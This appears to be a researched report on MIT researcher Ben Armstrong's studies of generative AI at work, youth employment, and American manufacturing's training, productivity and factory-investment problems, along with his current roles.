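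Armstrong and Shah set this history against forecasts of mass job losses. They cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could disrupt half of white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. (Amodei's forecast, which Axios reported in May 2025, was about entry-level white-collar jobs.) They reply that similar forecasts have failed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but the number of radiologists has since grown. A 2013 study estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, while a later study, using a slightly different method, estimated 9%.

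These failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust precise ones, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen this time, because they concerned less capable technology. Armstrong and Shah partly accept this, writing that the most extreme predictions "may yet come true" and that their findings do not show what will happen in the next three years. They mention, but do not assess, forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon, meaning AI that can do almost any job as well as a person. Such AI would seriously weaken their argument, since it could also do much of the checking they expect people to do.

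Employers also have less choice than the argument implies. If a competitor cuts costs by replacing staff, a company that prefers to retrain its workers may lose customers. Armstrong and Shah now acknowledge that this can happen with robots, since firms that buy robots may grow at their competitors' expense. They also found that suppliers were adding generative AI to software that companies already used, so neither managers nor workers decided whether to adopt it.

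### Ten levers for employers

Automation can fail in three ways, according to the report. Disuse means not automating where it would help, misuse means automating with poor results, and overuse means that the technology works but has harmful side effects, such as workers losing their skills. Armstrong and Shah offer ten "levers" to prevent these failures:

| Group | Lever | What an employer would do |
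|---|---|---|
| Principles | Gather evidence before scaling up | Check quality and rework as well as time saved |
| | One size does not fit all | Let people in the same job use AI differently |
| | Learn when to trust | Help workers judge which outputs to rely on |
| Outcomes | Minimise drudgery | Automate tasks that workers and managers both want gone |
| | Promote learning | Steer workers away from using AI only as a shortcut |
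| | Preserve teamwork | Keep some work shared, even if one person could do it |
| Investments | Interface design | Make it easy to see what the AI is doing, without overloading the user |
| | Domain expertise | Make sure users know the field well enough to check the AI |
| | Accountability | Check work at random, so that careless use has a cost |
| | New work | Redesign jobs around the time saved and the skills workers want |

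Armstrong and Shah base their approach to accountability on airport security, where random extra screenings keep staff alert. In their executive summary, they suggest that employers could insert errors on purpose and reward workers who catch them. For interfaces, they recommend existing tests of awareness and mental workload, which researchers developed for people who supervise machines.

Two of the levers may conflict. Novices often learn a field by doing its routine work, so an employer who automates all of it may also remove their training. The interim summary gives an example of how a company might avoid this. At a large corporation, each IT specialist looked after one software system, and AI could have taken over the routine part of the job. The company instead assigned the specialists to the most urgent problems in any of its systems, and they used AI to work outside their specialities.

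The advice draws on the interviews, earlier research on automation and the survey of workers in nine countries. The study did not compare companies that followed the advice with companies that did not, or measure wages and job quality before and after a company introduced a tool. The advice is therefore closer to informed judgement than to a tested programme. A later MIT Sloan article by Murray, *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, repeats it without new evidence.

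Another limitation is that the companies studied were large and old. Such firms change slowly, so, as Armstrong and Shah acknowledge, the study was likely to find slow change even if start-ups were reorganising work completely. The researchers also often interviewed managers, who may not know how a tool has affected the people using it. The survey can correct for this only in part, because it took place before many of the projects had matured. According to *How is this time different?*, the researchers had also expected from the start that companies would use AI for individual tasks and not whole jobs, which is what they found.

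### Agents and young workers in 2026

The fieldwork ended in 2025, as companies were starting to discuss AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Armstrong and Shah treat agents as a modest advance on robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps and hands anything unusual to a person. They accept that agents can handle work that is less routine, but expect this to make the human supervisor more important.

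This comparison now looks too cautious. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Software that follows a fixed script cannot do such work. OpenAI is not a typical employer, and its agents failed to complete more than half of these tasks without help, so people still have much to supervise. But if the success rate keeps rising, each supervisor will be able to oversee more work, and a company may need fewer supervisors.

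Evidence on jobs gives Armstrong more support, at least for workers as a whole. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Canada is a partial exception. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics.

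If AI is reducing employment, it may be doing so mainly through jobs that employers never fill. In November 2026, Axios described a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. A year earlier, Richard Locke, the dean of MIT Sloan, had said that leading consultancies and investment banks still came to recruit his students but hired fewer of them because AI had automated some of the work (The Tech, 2025).

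The absence of layoffs at the companies Armstrong studied is therefore weak evidence that AI is not reducing employment. A firm can keep all its staff, describe the change as gradual and still stop recruiting graduates. Armstrong and Shah noticed the slowdown in junior software hiring, and they expect that demand for entry-level workers may fall temporarily in fields such as medicine and computer science. Amodei's forecast is far more drastic than anything in the data so far, but it runs until 2030 and concerns entry-level jobs, where the evidence of harm is strongest.

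Armstrong and Shah think such fields will eventually need more experts, because someone has to interpret and test what AI produces, and they want training institutions to prepare those experts. Andrew McAfee, another MIT researcher, has warned companies that automating entry-level jobs could deprive them of their future workforce (Fore, 2026, *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*). But a company that trains a beginner pays for the training now and may later lose the worker to a competitor. Even employers who agree with Armstrong may therefore hire too few young people, because they hope to recruit experts whom other companies have trained.

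## American factories, their workforce and his present roles, 2021 to 2026

Small manufacturers also worry about training workers whom competitors will then hire. Armstrong studied the problem with Berger and William Bonvillian, of MIT's Office of Digital Learning. Their report from the MIT Initiative for Knowledge and Innovation in Manufacturing, *Advanced Technology, Advanced Training* (2021), draws on interviews with more than 30 manufacturing firms, as well as government officials and community colleges. A Defense Department manufacturing programme sponsored it. Armstrong was interim director of the MIT Industrial Performance Center that year, and a biography from the time lists among his projects a national plan for the manufacturing workforce, in partnership with the department. This is probably the same work, since the report consists largely of proposals for federal training policy.

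### The low-technology trap

Manufacturers had complained for years that they could not find skilled workers, and job openings rose from about 150,000 in 2010 to more than 500,000 in 2018. A shortage should push up wages, but average production pay, adjusted for inflation, was $24 an hour in 1978 and between $21 and $23 from 2000 to 2020.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that small firms had adapted by hiring inexperienced people for "will" and teaching them on the job. Executives told the researchers that a new worker needs two to five years to become self-sufficient. At one defence supplier, a trainee might see a particular task only a few times a year.

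The training problem is part of what the researchers call a low-wage, low-technology equilibrium. If a firm buys an advanced machine, it has to train its workers or recruit new ones, and either way they are likely to want more pay. If it keeps its old machines, it has no reason to hire people with newer skills, and its wages stay low. One firm they interviewed made specialty metal parts on 50-year-old equipment. At another, only 20% of the machines were computer-controlled.

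As interim director, Armstrong described this trap to *Forbes*, in remarks that MIT News reproduces, as a "lower-technology, lower-wage, lower-skill equilibrium" to which companies were adapting. In the 2021 report, he and his co-authors were more careful about skill, noting that low-wage firms are not necessarily low-skill, because difficult work on a machine several generations old can take a lot of ability. If many workers at these firms are already skilled, training alone will not raise their pay.

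They therefore proposed that the federal government support new machines and training together. The Defense Department could buy equipment and lease it to small suppliers, as the US Army did when it built 120 early computer-controlled machines. Neighbouring firms could share the cost of training, as five Ohio companies did in 2019 when they started a joint apprenticeship. A new Manufacturing Academy would collect courses and study which federal programmes work.

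Some firms told the researchers they could not afford new technology, and leasing would help them. Others said automation would not pay for their small batches. Old machines may be a sensible choice for these firms, and a subsidy could leave them with equipment they rarely use. The interviews do not show how many firms are in each group.

### Billion-dollar factories

A new factory can avoid the trap by starting with modern machines and hiring people to run them. In *Billion Dollar Factories*, Armstrong (2024) examined the boom in American factory investment from 2021 to 2023 and asked whether foreign-owned plants could make the firms around them more productive. He used a *Financial Times* database of investment projects, earlier economic research, case studies and interviews at chip companies.

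Spending on factory construction rose 174% between October 2020 and October 2023, from an annual rate of $75.6 billion to $206.8 billion. Armstrong counted about 50 announcements of new factories costing over $1 billion from 2021 to 2023, and put the foreign-owned share at about 40%. That would be around 20 factories, but elsewhere in the report he gives 39 foreign projects for the same years without explaining the difference.

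The earlier research he reviewed is encouraging. Foreign-owned firms in the United States pay about 7% more than comparable American ones, and each job they create appears to add half a job at American-owned companies. Most of the past benefits came from carmaking, however, while much of the new money is going into chips and batteries. Armstrong used the case studies to distinguish three roles that a foreign plant can play:

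- **An anchor brings a new kind of production to a region.** BMW came to South Carolina in 1993, sent new employees to Germany to learn, and worked with the state's technical colleges on training that other manufacturers could use.
- **An accelerator adds to an industry that is already there.** Novo Nordisk expanded in North Carolina's Research Triangle as the region's biotechnology grew.
- **An assimilator operates much like its neighbours.** Armstrong expected this of Stellantis in Michigan, because its Chrysler brands already had suppliers and workers there.

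Armstrong found that anchors do something new for the region and are open to outsiders. Toyota's Kentucky plant hosted 20,000 tours in 1991. It also scored its suppliers on their mistakes and helped them improve. One brake maker went from 62% to 99% in 18 months. As in his study of Pittsburgh and Cleveland, he traces a region's success partly to how its institutions work together.

He thought the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could become an anchor in Arizona, where it planned to spend $65 billion on three plants. TSMC had already brought the area's main training providers together, which they said no other employer had done. TSMC sponsored some of the research behind the report, although Armstrong states that he worked independently. He also reports that the company's earlier American venture, in Washington State, did not grow as planned and never adopted TSMC's most advanced processes.

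The evidence for openness comes mainly from successes, as does the evidence for Armstrong and Shah's automation remedies. Armstrong's main example of failure, Foxconn's display factory in Wisconsin, had a different problem: nobody in the region could make the right kind of glass.

In talks the same year, Armstrong questioned whether subsidies for such industries were the best starting point. His slides for a July talk, *Factories on the Frontier* (Armstrong, 2024), summarise the usual argument for subsidies, which is that the United States needs manufacturing for security and good jobs but cannot compete with low-wage countries in commodity products, so it should subsidise critical technologies such as chips and batteries. His alternative, "industrial learning", is to start with American factories that already compete and export, and to ask what others can learn from their technology, skills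 and risk-taking. He had presented three models of such factories at a seminar in April, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Factories on the Frontier* (2024).

A government could do both, since a subsidised chip plant also has to be run well. Armstrong lists "high-stakes experimentalism" among the conditions in which factories thrive, but companies that took large risks and went bankrupt may have had it too.

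### More workers, but no more output

In early 2026 Armstrong discussed national manufacturing figures on an MIT panel with Berger and Elisabeth Reynolds, his predecessor at the IPC. Armstrong's central puzzle, Stackpole reports in *Future manufacturing*, was that the United States has 12% to 15% more manufacturing workers than in 2010, but value added (the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy) has not risen. Manufacturing productivity has therefore fallen.

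Factory work has also lost most of its pay advantage. The wage premium was about 40% in the 1960s and 1970s and is now 2%, according to Stackpole, who does not attribute the comparison to any one speaker. The premium is still fairly healthy in the middle of the country. Along the coasts and in parts of the Southeast it is negative, so a worker can earn more at Amazon or Target than in an entry-level factory job.

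The three panellists stressed different causes and remedies:

| Speaker | Causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Cautious investment that preserves existing ways of working; too little expertise in automation and software; factories spread too widely to benefit from neighbours | Incentives to build new factories, particularly for established and small family-owned firms |
| Berger | Low wages, low technology and low skills that reinforce one another | Use defence contracts to make suppliers acquire more technology |
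| Reynolds | Chinese competition in advanced industries; tariffs that hurt small and medium-sized manufacturers | Faster adoption of AI |

Berger's proposal could reach many firms, since roughly 40% of the small manufacturers in an MIT survey had held a defence contract in the previous ten years.

Armstrong's employment figure is slightly high for 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 11.5 million factory workers in 2010, and Stackpole gives a total of roughly 12.7 million after job losses in 2025, about 10% more. But New England had 4.1% fewer factory jobs in September 2026 than in January 2010, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Can New England’s diminished manufacturing sector see growth again?* (2026). Manufacturers there say that people know little about factory work or think badly of it, and some of their awareness campaigns reach children as young as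 five. Relatively low pay may be a simpler reason they struggle to recruit, given the negative wage premium on the coasts.

The stagnation in manufacturing productivity is well established. Productivity grew 1% in manufacturing between 2008 and 2024, compared with 28% in all non-farm business, according to *Don’t Worry About Manufacturing Jobs. Worry About Manufacturing Productivity* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

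The size of the decline since 2010 is less certain. If output stayed flat while the workforce grew by 12%, output per worker fell by about 11%. This matches ITIF's figure only if productivity rose by about 13% between 2008 and 2010, which is a lot for two years. Part of the gap may come from different measures, since productivity can mean output per worker or per hour.

The low-technology trap also does not easily explain the timing of the slowdown. ITIF dates the sharp slowdown in productivity growth to 2005, but in the 2021 training study, Armstrong and his co-authors showed that investment per worker at small plants had stagnated for decades, including years when measured productivity was rising. The trap may keep small firms unproductive without explaining why growth across the whole industry stopped when it did. Armstrong and his co-authors also mention that earlier statistics may have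 exaggerated the growth, in which case the slowdown was less sudden than it looks.

### Can factories still supply good jobs?

Even if productivity recovers, manufacturing may not provide many more good jobs. In *Behind the Curve*, the Harvard economist Robert Lawrence argues that manufacturing's share of employment rises as a country develops, peaks and then falls, much as farming's share did. The US share peaked in the late 1950s. As goods become cheaper, people spend the savings on services, and the remaining factory work requires more software and engineering. Lawrence finds the same pattern in countries with trade surpluses and deficits, including Japan, South Korea and China.

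Lawrence also estimates that if American factories produced enough to close the entire $1.2 trillion trade deficit in manufactured goods, manufacturing's share of the economy would rise from 7.9% to 9.7%. That would be a large gain for the industry, but more than 90% of the economy would still be elsewhere. He would rather help workers directly, through training, wage supplements, unemployment insurance and more housing.

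Armstrong's evidence supports Lawrence on several points. Lawrence's theory is about manufacturing's share, so the factory jobs added since 2010 do not contradict it, and the loss of the wage premium suggests that factory jobs are no longer especially good. Lawrence expects most of the new chip work to go to people with specialised degrees, and Armstrong found that TSMC was recruiting mainly college graduates. The company expected its $65 billion investment in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, or nearly $11 million per job, not counting construction workers and suppliers.

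The same report gives some reason for hope about workers without degrees. In Arizona, TSMC had begun to hire technicians without four-year degrees and had set up apprenticeships for them. Chip packaging firms and equipment suppliers also need such workers. BMW's plant shows that a company can bring skilled factory work to a region with little experience of it, but one good plant is little evidence of how many such jobs the whole country can support.

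Armstrong and Lawrence differ most over what policy can change. Lawrence's international comparison is strong evidence that governments cannot restore manufacturing's old share of jobs. It is weaker evidence that they cannot raise productivity, because Armstrong and his co-authors found that productivity grew in competitor countries after 2010 while it fell in the United States. Better technology and management might close the productivity gap, but they might also let factories produce the same amount with fewer people. Armstrong's remedies would therefore add jobs only if sales grew faster than output per worker.

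Armstrong has reasons besides jobs to support manufacturing. The MIT Industrial Performance Center also wants domestic factories for military supply, for emergencies such as a pandemic, and because inventors benefit from being close to production. These reasons would hold even if Lawrence is right about employment.

### Present roles and unfinished work

Much of Armstrong's manufacturing research now takes place within the Initiative for New Manufacturing (INM), which MIT launched in May 2025. In *MIT announces the Initiative for New Manufacturing*, Dizikes describes its aims as bringing advanced technology back into American industry, strengthening crucial sectors and creating jobs. The MIT Initiative for New Manufacturing team page lists Berger as one of four faculty co-directors.

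By its first anniversary, INM had eight industry members, including Siemens, Amgen and First Solar. Manufacturing Dive reports that it had received 50 faculty research proposals and funded eight. Its researchers had visited factories in Iowa, Ohio, Wisconsin and Shenzhen, China. Armstrong and the IPC also led the Factory Observatory, a programme of factory visits for students, according to *MIT's Initiative for New Manufacturing builds momentum*, a June 2026 article from MIT's mechanical engineering department.

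His current posts, with the date of the evidence for each, are:

| Role | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director and research scientist, IPC | MIT Industrial Performance Center profile | Online 31 August 2026 |
| Co-lead, Work of the Future Initiative | MIT Industrial Performance Center profile | Online 31 August 2026 |
| Director, New Manufacturing Research Program, INM | MIT Initiative for New Manufacturing team page | Online January 2026 |
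| Leader, with the IPC, of the Factory Observatory | MIT MechE | June 2026 |
| Teacher of courses on automated systems and the manufacturing workforce | MIT Industrial Performance Center short biography | Undated |

INM planned to publish eight white papers in June 2026 as part of a wider study of the future of manufacturing. They were not on the MIT Industrial Performance Center's publications list on 24 June, but INM may have published them separately or later.

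Armstrong's book on American manufacturing competitiveness also appears unfinished. Cambridge's notice for his April 2024 seminar listed it among his current projects, and so did his MIT Industrial Performance Center profile at the end of August 2026.
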